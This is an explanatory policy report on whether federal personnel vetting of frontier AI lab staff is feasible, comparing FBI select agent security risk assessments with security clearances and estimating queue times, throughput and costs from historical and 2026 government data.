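# Government vetting of frontier AI lab staff: capacity, delay and cost

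## What government vetting checks and how its speed is measured

Personnel vetting means checking a person's background before trusting them with something secret or dangerous. The US federal government does this on a large scale for people who need classified information, and on a much smaller scale for people who handle select agents. These are pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium, that US law allows only registered organisations and approved people to possess. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, choose and check their own staff, but in 2026 officials and members of Congress began to discuss a larger government role. A mandatory scheme would put employees of labs, cloud providers and contractors in a queue for federal approval. The length of the queue would depend on how thorough the checks are and how many cases the vetting staff can finish.

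### Model weights and the people who can copy them

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but copying the finished files costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. Ordinary customers have no access to the weights, because they send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. Some people at the company do need access to the files for their work.

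Two recent criminal cases explain much of the interest in insiders. A former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Press accounts of the two cases don't mention copied model weights, but the cases are relevant to how much an insider can access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects.

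Vetting addresses only part of the danger. Background checks do not stop an outside hacker who takes over an honest employee's account. Unless the checks continue after approval, they also miss an employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruits a year later.

Labs already hire counter-intelligence staff, but a company cannot search the government's intelligence files. State law also limits the checks labs can make. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) gives the example of California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. A California employer that buys an investigative report on a worker from a third party must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the worker request a copy. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, since companies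 do not want to give a counter-intelligence assessment to its subject. If the government did the checking, it could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation.

### Where US policy stands

The main federal text on the subject is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. In section 4(c), Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships "may include" six forms of help, among them "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence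 and running joint exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Under that wording, a company can decline, and an agency can set up a partnership without vetting anyone. Section 4(c) does not specify which check the government would run, who would be checked, or who would pay.

It is unclear whether any agency had begun vetting lab staff under section 4(c) by December 2026. A month after the signing, Just Security described the help as a possibility. A lack of announcements would prove little, because the administration has kept related work private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised a framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August but had not published it weeks later.

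That testing framework comes from a separate executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Trump stated in the order that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues nonetheless advise labs to consider which employees will need security clearances, because the government's benchmarking process is classified (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Those employees would need clearances to see the government's secrets, but their access to their own company's weights would not depend on the result.

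No federal law appears to require the government to vet everyone who can access a frontier model's weights. The AI safety accord that six technology chief executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and campaigners were still urging Congress to act in early December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised on 4 November that within "the next week or two" the government would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to US labs, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would help confirm whether any law requires this vetting.

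The pending bill closest to the subject is S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September. It would cover companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) lists personnel vetting policies among the things these contractors would have to report. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that they would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to model weights. Any vetting scheme would need that information first, but the bill would not give the government a say over who has access.

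Other proposals are further off. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act, the bill that sets policy for the intelligence agencies, calls for an "AI Security Playbook" that covers protecting weights and adjudicating clearances, according to the jobs site ClearanceJobs. At the start of December, the annual defence bill was still open and lawmakers were trying to attach AI chip controls to it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

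Export control law already requires government approval of individual people in some cases. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Where the rule requires a licence, the company files one application per person, with a résumé that officials assess for the risk of diversion. The rule does not cover US citizens, and according to Just Security, it affects few lab employees because most never touch controlled technology. For part of June 2026, however, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models.

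### A records check and a judgement

A government that wanted to vet lab staff already has two methods it could use, which differ sharply in depth. The security risk assessment (SRA) is the FBI's electronic records check on a person who seeks access to select agents. A security clearance is a decision that someone may see classified information. Officials make that decision after an investigation and a judgement of the whole person.

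| | Security risk assessment | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, after the FBI's check | Adjudicators at a federal agency, after an investigation that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually conducts |
| What the check covers | Government records, searched for listed grounds such as a felony conviction | Records, a long questionnaire, interviews, finances, foreign ties and conduct |
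| How long approval lasts | Up to three years, then renewal | No single fixed term; it continues while the job requires access, subject to further checks |

An SRA begins when the laboratory's responsible official requests access for a named person, who receives an identifying number, fills in a form and supplies fingerprints. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) then searches its records, and the regulators authorise or refuse access based on the result, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. BRAG checks whether the applicant is a "restricted person", someone barred by law from access. The grounds include a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, flight from justice, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

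Most of these are yes-or-no facts, so a small unit can check them quickly. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, regulators may also refuse access to anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes or of being an agent of a foreign power, or when public health requires it.

As a way to protect AI weights, this method is weak against espionage because a records search finds only what somebody has already recorded. The nationality restriction applies to citizens of countries that the State Department has designated as repeat supporters of international terrorism, and it exempts US permanent residents. China is not among those countries, so a Chinese citizen with a valid visa and a clean record would normally pass. Press accounts of the OpenAI case give no sign of an earlier government record that an SRA would have found.

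The clearance process is meant to detect this kind of risk. The applicant lists past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts and debts, and investigators verify the answers and may interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against a directive known as SEAD-4, whose factors include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial trouble. A single fact need not decide the outcome. For example, a debt that the applicant is paying off may matter little unless the applicant hid it. Weighing the findings takes time and trained people, so the wait for a clearance is longer. The government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. It has been replacing that cycle with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks to flag new problems after approval.

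With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure cited by Just Security. Many of them are citizens by now, so the figure overstates how many are ineligible, but a rule requiring everyone to hold a clearance would still exclude some of them. An SRA is open to foreigners who are lawfully in the country.

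Just Security recommends that labs scale the check to the harm a person could do. For most staff, the check would cover only immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would also face a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance. The scheme's cost depends on how many people fall into the last group, which in turn depends on how access is defined. Under the select agent rules, a person has access if he or she has "the ability to gain possession" of the material. Applied to AI, that wording would cover a systems administrator who could open the weight files but never has.

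### Throughput, inventory, backlog and waiting time

Four measures describe a vetting unit's performance. Throughput is the number of cases it finishes in a given period. Inventory is the number of cases it has received but not finished. Backlog is the part of the inventory that is older than the unit's time target, although news reports often use the word for all open cases. End-to-end time is the number of days from initiation, when the applicant and employer begin the forms, through investigation and adjudication to the recorded decision.

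Reported processing times depend on when the agency starts counting. An agency that counts from the day its investigators receive a complete file leaves out the days an applicant spends correcting the form. The Federal Select Agent Program warns that a date of birth that differs between two systems, a missing signature or a form sent to the wrong office can cause delays. The employer has to wait through these delays even if the agency's statistics exclude them.

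Inventory and waiting time are connected by a formula that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

average inventory = arrivals per day × average days in the system

If a hypothetical unit receives 10 cases a day and has 300 open, the average wait is 300 divided by 10, or 30 days. A new case joins a line of 300, which the unit works through in 30 days if it clears 10 a day. The formula still holds if the unit handles urgent cases first, because that changes who waits but not the average wait, as long as each case takes the same work. It also works for each stage. If 60 of the 300 cases are in initiation, 200 in investigation and 40 in adjudication, the average case spends 6, 20 and 4 days in those stages, respectively.

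It is easy to use the backlog in place of the inventory by mistake, or to confuse working days with calendar days. If 120 of the 300 cases are past their target, dividing 120 by 10 gives 12 days, which is not the average wait for all cases or for the late ones. If the 10 cases arrive per working day, the average wait is 30 working days, or six calendar weeks.

Little's law describes a system in rough balance, where as many cases leave as arrive. Suppose the hypothetical unit loses staff and finishes only 8 cases a day while 10 arrive. Its inventory grows by 2 a day, from 300 to 600 in 150 days. A person who then joins the back of the line will wait 75 days (600 divided by 8). Dividing by arrivals would give only 60 days, so it is better to divide by throughput when a queue is growing.

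A new vetting mandate would create a backlog on its first day, since people who already work at the labs would all need approval at once. If 3,000 of them applied to the same unit on one morning, and it kept receiving 10 new cases and finishing 10 cases a day, its inventory would jump to 3,300 and the average wait for new cases would settle at 330 days. The wait would stay that long because the unit would have only enough capacity to match new arrivals. Clearing the extra 3,000 cases in 300 days would take another 10 decisions a day, double the original throughput. Renewals would use some of that added capacity afterwards, but most of it would be idle. If approval lasted three years, as an SRA can, those 3,000 people would need renewals at a rate of about 1,000 a year, or 4 every working day.

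An average can also hide the longest delays, which hurt an employer most. Federal clearance statistics often cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. If nine applicants wait 20 days and a tenth waits 300, the mean wait is 48 days, but it falls to 20 when the slowest case is left out.

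## How many people the FBI's select agent unit can vet

The FBI has carried out SRAs since 2003, when a new law made approval compulsory for people who already worked with select agents. A vetting mandate for AI labs would likewise cover people already in their jobs. BRAG received 9,720 applications in seven months and had not finished 3,855 of them by the legal deadline. Justice Department inspectors later recorded the unit's staffing, applications received and cases completed, which is enough to calculate how many cases one employee finished in a month.

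### The steps of a security risk assessment

The searches in an SRA are electronic, but people do some of the work at every step, and several steps depend on someone outside the FBI.

| Step | Who does the work | Who else may hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Request for access and identifying number | The laboratory's responsible official | Nobody |
| Form FD-961, photograph and fingerprints | The applicant and the responsible official | Local police, who take the prints |
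| Data entry and assignment | BRAG staff | The postal service, for new applicants |
| Database searches | A BRAG analyst | Courts, hospitals, immigration officials |
| Finding on whether the person is restricted | BRAG | The applicant, if BRAG needs more documents |
| Decision on access | The CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Nobody |

A first-time applicant has a local police department take fingerprints on two cards. Most departments charge for this, according to the FBI's (2023) instructions for the form. The applicant then sends the cards, the form and a photograph in one package to BRAG's office in Clarksburg, West Virginia. Both the applicant and the responsible official must sign by hand. BRAG does not process a form with blank answers or a signature more than 90 days old. Anyone who answers "yes" or "unsure" to a question such as one about past convictions must attach court papers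 or other evidence.

BRAG does not accept electronic fingerprints. According to the FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2024), the fingerprint system would return the result to the agency that sent the prints, not to BRAG. Agencies also often mark such prints "do not retain", whereas BRAG needs the FBI to keep them so that a later arrest triggers an alert. People renewing an approval can email the form and normally need no new prints. They made up about 65 per cent of applicants in fiscal 2020, so most applicants can now apply without using the post.

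Once a package arrives, staff enter it into a database and a lead analyst assigns the case. The assigned analyst searches more than a dozen sources, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). These sources include fingerprint files from the FBI, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Canadian police, as well as immigration and mental health records, the no-fly list and classified FBI case files. The analyst also uses court websites and a commercial legal database. Whether a conviction bars someone depends on the longest sentence the crime could carry, not the sentence the judge gave, so an analyst who finds an old conviction may have to obtain the court record and look up the state's law.

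An applicant with no matches probably takes little of an analyst's time, but a match can add months to the decision. BRAG officials said that collecting everything needed for one decision took between two weeks and six months, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). Many state and local courts kept their records on paper, and some mental institutions were reluctant to share theirs. Sometimes the immigration and counter-terrorism offices could not run a search with the details BRAG sent, so BRAG had to ask the applicant for a birth certificate or registration number. More courts have put their records online since then, but BRAG still relies on records held by other institutions.

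Foreign applicants must already be in the United States with a valid immigration status when they apply. If the form arrives before they enter the country, the immigration search shows no record of legal entry, and BRAG classes them as restricted persons. A work permit alone is not enough. An AI lab under the same rules could not start the check on a foreign recruit until that person had moved to the United States.

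BRAG emails its results to the regulators weekly, and the FBI keeps monitoring the people the regulators approve. The FBI's fingerprint system automatically notifies BRAG if one of them is arrested anywhere in the country, and Homeland Security does the same when a foreign-born person's fingerprints appear in a new transaction.

### The 2003 start-up

The Bioterrorism Act became law in June 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people the previous autumn. In December the CDC and the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring existing workers to apply by 11 April 2003 and have approval by 12 November. The FBI director did not assign the vetting to the division that runs BRAG until 25 March, 17 days before applications were due.

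Only 1,108 applications, 11 per cent of the eventual total, arrived on time. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published monthly counts of new and pending applications. The last column below is calculated from those counts as the cases pending at the start of a period, plus the new ones, minus those still pending at the end.

| Period in 2003 | Applications received | Pending at the end | Finished |
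|---|---|---|---|
| To 30 April | 1,108 | 1,105 | 3 |
| May | 1,601 | 2,706 | 0 |
| June | 2,285 | 4,402 | 589 |
| July | 1,790 | 5,625 | 567 |
| August | 703 | 5,806 | 522 |
| September | 645 | 5,276 | 1,175 |
| October | 727 | 3,657 | 2,346 |
| 1–12 November | 861 | 3,855 | 663 |
| Total | 9,720 | | 5,865 |

The inspectors counted applications received up to 11 April and then up to the end of May, so the May row includes any that arrived later in April. The finished cases include 600 that applicants or laboratories withdrew.

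BRAG completed almost no checks in its first seven weeks. The FBI had staffed the new unit with 18 temporary employees from the office that checks gun buyers' backgrounds. They already knew how to search criminal records but had no established procedure for select agent checks.

Incomplete files were the next problem. Of the 9,720 applications, 3,948 (41 per cent) lacked something BRAG needed, such as the form itself, an answer on it or a legible set of fingerprints. BRAG sent laboratories thousands of letters asking for the missing items, and replies sometimes took months. Meanwhile the queue grew to about 5,800 in August. If BRAG had worked strictly in order of arrival, a person who joined the queue at the end of July would have waited more than four months, until about the second week of December.

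BRAG would probably have missed the deadline even if all 9,720 applications had arrived complete on the first day. It estimated that with the 18 temporary staff it could process about 1,200 cases a month, which is 8,400 in seven months, or 1,320 too few. It finished 5,865, leaving a shortfall of 3,855. On this arithmetic, about a third of the shortfall came from having too few staff for the deadline, and the rest from late files, incomplete files and the slow start.

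The October figure of 2,346 is almost double BRAG's stated capacity. Even if all 600 withdrawals had fallen in that month, the staff would still have decided more than 1,700 cases. They had probably done most of the searches earlier and could close the cases as soon as missing documents arrived. A month's count can therefore be a poor measure of that month's work.

On 31 October, 12 days before the deadline, the FBI sent the temporary staff back and replaced them with a permanent team of nine (a manager, a supervisor and seven specialists). BRAG's estimate of its capacity fell from 1,200 cases a month to 500. The inspectors blamed the drop on the smaller headcount and the need to train the new staff.

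At the deadline, 908 of the 3,855 pending applications were still incomplete, and those applicants could not lawfully work with select agents. The regulators could give provisional access to the other 2,947. BRAG counted a case as backlog only if 45 days had passed since the application was complete. That applied to 628 cases, about a sixth of all pending applications.

BRAG cleared the queue by June 2004, as it had predicted. Pending cases fell to 2,652 at the end of December 2003, 1,566 in March and 401 in June, then averaged 339 for the rest of the year. The inspectors concluded that the FBI was managing the programme effectively, which is fair for the second half of 2004. Their conclusion also gives the peak as 3,855 pending cases, although their own chart shows about 5,800 in August 2003.

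People who already held security clearances still needed an SRA. In October 2003 a Pentagon official asked the FBI to exempt 400 such employees, arguing that the SRA duplicated their background investigations. The FBI refused because the law allowed no such exemption. The inspectors found that the SRA covered some databases that investigators did not routinely search for a top secret clearance, including a terrorist-tracking database and veterans' mental health records. Lab employees with clearances could also need a second check unless Congress wrote an exemption into an AI vetting law.

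### What one employee can finish

Dividing BRAG's stated capacity by its staff gives a first estimate of output per person:

- Temporary staff: 1,200 cases a month ÷ 18 people = 67 each
- Permanent staff: 500 cases a month ÷ 9 people = 56 each
- Permanent specialists only: 500 cases a month ÷ 7 people = 71 each

Handling 67 cases in a month of 21 working days means about three a day. The inspectors described all 18 temporary staff as specialists, so the fair comparison is between 67 and 71. On that basis, the new team was no slower per person despite its inexperience, and capacity fell only because the team was smaller. However, BRAG supplied both capacities as round numbers, so the difference between 67 and 71 means little.

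Those claims can be checked against the cases BRAG finished. The table below assumes that the permanent team stayed at nine people through 2004, because the inspectors give no later headcount.

| Period | Staff | Cases finished a month | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2003 | 18 | 1,040 | 58 |
| 13 November–31 December 2003 | 9 | 950 | 105 |
| 1 January–19 September 2004 | 9 | 540 | 60 |
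| 20 September–31 December 2004 | 9 | 280 | 31 |

Nine people could not be expected to sustain a rate of 950 cases a month. That figure comes from only seven weeks, in which BRAG closed 1,527 cases and the number of incomplete applications in the queue fell from 908 to 462. As in October, many of the cases were probably already close to a decision. Up to 480 of the closed cases may have been withdrawals.

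The low rate at the end of 2004 has a different cause. The old queue had gone by then, and only about 260 new applications a month were arriving, which limited how many cases the staff could finish.

The period from January to mid-September 2004 is the best test of BRAG's stated capacity of 500 cases a month. BRAG finished 4,653 cases in 263 days, or about 540 a month, so its forecast was about right, if slightly low. Its capacity was probably higher than 540, because the queue was nearly empty by June. New applications averaged about 270 a month. If they arrived evenly, BRAG received about 1,630 in the first half of the year. It also cut its queue by 2,251, so it would have finished about 3,880 cases in those six months, or 650 a month and 72 a month per employee.

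Withdrawn applications, which made up 8 per cent of the cases BRAG had closed by the end of 2004, slightly inflate all these counts. Allowing for that, 55 to 70 cases a month per employee, counting managers as employees, is a reasonable range for a unit that always has cases to work on.

The 2003 and 2004 figures suit a new AI scheme in one respect, because almost every applicant was applying for the first time, as they would be under the new scheme. BRAG's work today is mostly renewals, which arrive without fingerprint cards and are for people it has already checked. But analysts now search more databases for each person than they did in 2003, and it is unclear whether better software has made up for the extra searches.

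### How long an SRA took after the queue cleared

The inspectors give 45 days as BRAG's target, as its average processing time and as the time within which it "routinely" finished. An average of 45 days would normally mean that many cases took longer. BRAG calculated the average from cases it closed over three months. If those included old cases from 2003, the average would be too high an estimate for a new applicant in late 2004.

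Little's law gives an independent estimate of the average wait. Between 20 September and 31 December 2004, 885 applications arrived in 103 days, or 8.6 a day. With an average of 339 pending, the wait was 339 ÷ 8.6, or about 39 days. BRAG counted time only from when an application was complete, and about 40 of the pending cases at that time were incomplete. Without those, the estimate is about 35 days. Both results support the claim that a typical case took less than 45 days.

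Applicants waited longer than that, because BRAG counted a case as pending only from when staff entered it in the database until they reached a finding. That count excluded the time taken by the police appointment, the form, the post and the regulators' final decision.

### Present workload

The select agent workforce is small and slowly shrinking. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations had approval to handle select agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The number of organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. Universities and federal laboratories account for about two-thirds of the approvals, and companies for 13 per cent. The average organisation has about 39 approved people. A frontier AI lab could have many more, which might ease the paperwork because BRAG would have fewer responsible officials to train.

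The regulators granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, or about 351 a month. The number of SRAs was probably somewhat lower, because a person approved at two organisations is counted twice but doesn't need a new SRA for the second approval. The effect of this double counting looks minor, since the 8,902 people held only 9,225 approvals between them.

The FBI's own paperwork filings count assessments directly. The figures for fiscal 2008 and 2013 come from earlier versions of the FBI's *Supporting Statement*.

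| Fiscal year | SRAs | SRAs a month | Stated cost of each | Total cost to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4,784 | 399 | $181 | $865,904 |
| 2013 | 3,796 | 316 | $181 | $687,076 |
| 2023 | 3,007 | 251 | $266 | $799,862 |

In November 2003 BRAG expected its team of nine to finish 500 cases a month, but it did not reach that rate in any of these years. The current numbers therefore measure how many people apply rather than how many BRAG could handle.

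The workload depends heavily on how long an approval lasts. If everyone stays in the job, the number of assessments a year is the number of approved people divided by the approval term in years. For 8,902 people and a three-year term, that is 2,967 a year, close to the 3,007 that BRAG received in fiscal 2023. Approvals lasted five years until June 2011, when the regulators shortened the term on the advice of a federal working group on laboratory security. Under the five-year term, the same workforce would need 1,780 assessments a year, so the change increased the minimum workload by two-thirds. Renewals rose from 51 per cent of applicants in fiscal 2013, according to the FBI's *Supporting Statement* for that period, to the 65 per cent reported for 2020. Total volume still fell, probably because there were fewer people to check.

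The FBI has published a higher count of the workforce. Its July 2024 presentation gives 10,736 people under continuous monitoring: 8,721 from organisations registered with the CDC and 2,015 from those registered with the Department of Agriculture. This is 1,834 more than the regulators counted five months later. The FBI does not explain the difference, but there are several possible reasons:

- Someone who works at organisations under both regulators may appear in both of the FBI's totals. The regulators' figures suggest that this accounts for a few hundred people at most.
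- People who own or control a private laboratory need an SRA even if they never handle a pathogen. The FBI may monitor some who are not on the regulators' list.
- The FBI may keep people on its list for a time after they leave. It counted 264 active organisations in July, against the 230 that the regulators had registered in December, so its records seem to cover some that had left the programme.

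The regulators' figure of 8,902 is the better one for measuring how many people hold approval, since the regulators grant and end access.

### Cost, fees and unpublished figures

The FBI puts its average cost at $266 per SRA in 2024 prices. It gives no breakdown, so it is unclear whether this includes office space, computer systems or the continuous monitoring. Its earlier estimate was $181 in both the 2009 and 2014 filings, which suggests that nobody recalculated it in between. The FBI's estimate also leaves out the work of the CDC, the Department of Agriculture, and the courts and police departments that supply records and fingerprints.

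Neither the form nor the filings mention a fee for the assessment, so the government appears to pay for it. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) estimates that each applicant spends an hour and a half and $22.09, made up of $15 for a photograph, $3.07 for postage and $4.02 for travel. The estimate omits any police charge for fingerprinting and allows only five minutes' travel each way to have the prints taken. It also omits the hours that the laboratory's responsible official spends checking forms and answering questions from BRAG.

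The current size of BRAG's staff does not appear in its presentation, its paperwork filings or the regulators' annual report. The presentation names a programme manager, a supervisory analyst and a lead analyst, and refers to other analysts without giving their number. If an employee costs the FBI between $100,000 and $150,000 a year, including benefits, the total cost of $799,862 would pay for five to eight people, similar to the permanent team of 2003. This is only a guess at the current team's size, since the cost per employee is an assumption and the FBI may charge some staff to other budgets.

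In the 2024 filing, the FBI says applicants must send the form and fingerprints together because BRAG lacks the staff to match them if they arrive separately. The same sentence appears in the 2014 filing, so the statement is weak evidence about current staffing.

The same documents don't give a current processing time either. Applicants should submit renewals in the last 90 days before an approval expires, which suggests that the FBI expects to finish most of them within three months. Laboratories can ask for faster processing in cases such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher.

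No annual report with SRA figures for 2025 appears to be available. The regulators published a summary of their 2025 work in June 2026, but it covers how quickly they issue inspection reports (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). The most recent published average time for an SRA in these sources is the inspectors' figure of 45 days, which is more than 20 years old.

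## How long security clearances take and what they cost

Clearances take far longer than SRAs, and the government publishes much more recent data on them. Contractor employees applying for their first top secret clearance waited an average of 243 days for a final decision, compared with 197 days for a secret clearance, according to figures DCSA presented in summer 2026 and ClearanceJobs reported. These appear to be the latest figures for contractor staff, the closest match to AI lab employees because they also work for private companies.

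### Contractor times by stage

DCSA gave the figures to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and companies discuss the rules for contractors that handle classified information. The figures are averages across all cases, in calendar days.

| Stage | Top secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
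| End-to-end | 243 | 197 |

Adjudication accounts for 52 per cent of the wait for a top secret clearance and 59 per cent for a secret one. The deeper investigation for top secret clearance takes 38 days longer, but the other two stages take about the same time at both levels. Requiring secret clearances instead of top secret ones would therefore shorten the average wait by only 46 days, or 19 per cent.

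At the committee's March meeting, an industry member complained that adjudication times were rising and asked DCSA for the root causes, according to NISPPAC (2026).

Many people start work after a preliminary determination, before the final decision, so the totals overstate how long a typical new employee waits to start work. The law sets no fixed time limit for the final decision. Jones explains in *DCSA Processing Times* that a 2004 act required agencies to plan for decisions within 60 days "to the extent practical", but that Congress repealed that standard in December 2023 without setting a new number.

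### Why the published figures are hard to compare

*How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (ClearanceJobs, March 2026) gave shorter contractor times of 227 days for top secret and 156 days for secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025). These averages are not directly comparable with the summer figures because they covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, a method that dates from the 2004 act. The Performance Accountability Council, the officials who oversee vetting reform, switched to counting all cases from the third quarter (April to June 2026). This change may explain some of the 41-day increase in the average wait for a secret clearance over those six months.

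The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives DCSA's investigation times for that quarter both ways. It groups cases into moderate risk, which includes secret clearances, and high risk, which includes top secret ones.

| DCSA investigations, April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | All cases | Slowest 10% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 49 days | 57 days | about 129 days |
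| High risk | 67 days | 82 days | about 217 days |

The last column follows from the other two. If the fastest 90% of high-risk cases average 67 days and all high-risk cases average 82, the slowest 10% must average (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days. Because the council rounds its figures, the 217 could be off by about 10 days either way.

Counting every case adds 15 days to the high-risk average and 8 days to the moderate-risk average, but these figures cover only the investigation stage. Without contractor adjudication times calculated both ways, we cannot tell how much of the 41-day increase is real.

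Some government figures are far shorter because they cover only the investigation, not initiation or adjudication, and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, high-risk investigations fell from 157 days to 60, and moderate-risk ones from 68 to 40. A lab that planned around these figures would expect a decision months too early. They may also be out of date, because the council's main report for the same quarter gives 67 days for high-risk investigations and 49 for moderate-risk ones, and Jones found that the 60-day figure had already appeared in the previous quarter's supplement.

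Government-wide averages also understate how long clearances take for contractors. From October to December 2025, the fastest 90 per cent of top secret clearances took an average of 205 days government-wide and 227 days for contractors. For secret clearances, the averages were 92 and 156 days.

### Why a faster investigation may not shorten the wait

Investigation used to be the slowest stage across government. In July to September 2025, high-risk cases spent 168 of their 220 days in investigation and 40 in adjudication, according to an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. DCSA has since cut its own high-risk investigation time from 157 days to 67, measured on the fastest 90 per cent of cases. For contractors, adjudication is now the slower stage, which limits how much faster investigations can shorten their wait.

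Little's law shows why. Suppose 100 contractor employees apply for a top secret clearance each day and adjudicators decide 100 cases a day. At the summer 2026 processing times, 9,700 cases are in investigation (97 days × 100) and 12,600 are in adjudication (126 days × 100). Suppose DCSA then hires more investigators, who halve the number of cases in investigation to 4,850 and the investigation time to 48.5 days.

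The 4,850 files they have finished now go to the adjudicators, who still decide 100 a day. The adjudicators' inventory grows to 17,450 cases, and their stage lengthens to 174.5 days. A new applicant waits 20 + 48.5 + 174.5 = 243 days, the same as before. The total would fall only if adjudicators decided more than 100 cases a day for long enough to shrink their inventory.

Something like this may have happened in late 2025, when contractor adjudication times rose as DCSA's investigations sped up. The evidence is only suggestive, because the published data do not include the number of contractor cases the adjudicators decide.

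The effect varies by agency. Across government, the end-to-end time for high-risk cases was 220 days in July–September 2025, then fell to 205 the next quarter and a reported 148 the quarter after that. The last figure is identical to a projection the council published three months earlier, so it may not be a measured result. If it is right, adjudicators at most agencies kept up with the faster investigations.

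Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The wait therefore depends partly on which agency decides. An AI vetting scheme could avoid the contractor adjudication queue by giving the decisions to another agency, but that agency would need enough adjudicators.

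### The inventory and continuous vetting

DCSA had about 259,000 investigations pending in the last quarter of fiscal 2024. The number fell to 162,000 a year later and to a low of 98,000 in January 2026, slightly below the council's target of 100,000. By the third quarter of fiscal 2026 it was above 152,000, an increase of about 55 per cent in half a year.

The Performance Accountability Council gives two causes. One is a surge in requests from the military and other agencies, which were filling mission-critical posts, hiring seasonal staff and upgrading positions to a higher level of vetting. The other is continuous vetting. When an automated check turns up something that needs explaining, DCSA may have to open a follow-up investigation. The inventory of these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter, an increase that equals about a third of the rise since January. DCSA officials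 told NISPPAC that contractors had also been requesting more initial investigations since February.

The council's main report for the quarter gives a total of 121,000 cases, while its other report gives 152,000. The lower count may exclude follow-up cases, since their number is close to the gap of 31,000, but the council does not explain the difference. Jones found that the council had also revised its figures for earlier quarters downwards by 8,000 to 32,000 cases without saying why. Both counts show that the inventory is growing again.

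Reported waiting times cover cases that finish in a given quarter, so the growth will take time to appear in them. A top secret case that closed in mid-May 2026 after 243 days had begun in mid-September 2025. At that pace, people who applied in spring 2026, when the inventory was rising, would appear in the averages only around the end of the year.

Continuous vetting has almost entirely replaced periodic reinvestigation, which DCSA stopped offering at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The automated checks are cheap, but people must review the alerts. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that the number of alerts that needed review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025.

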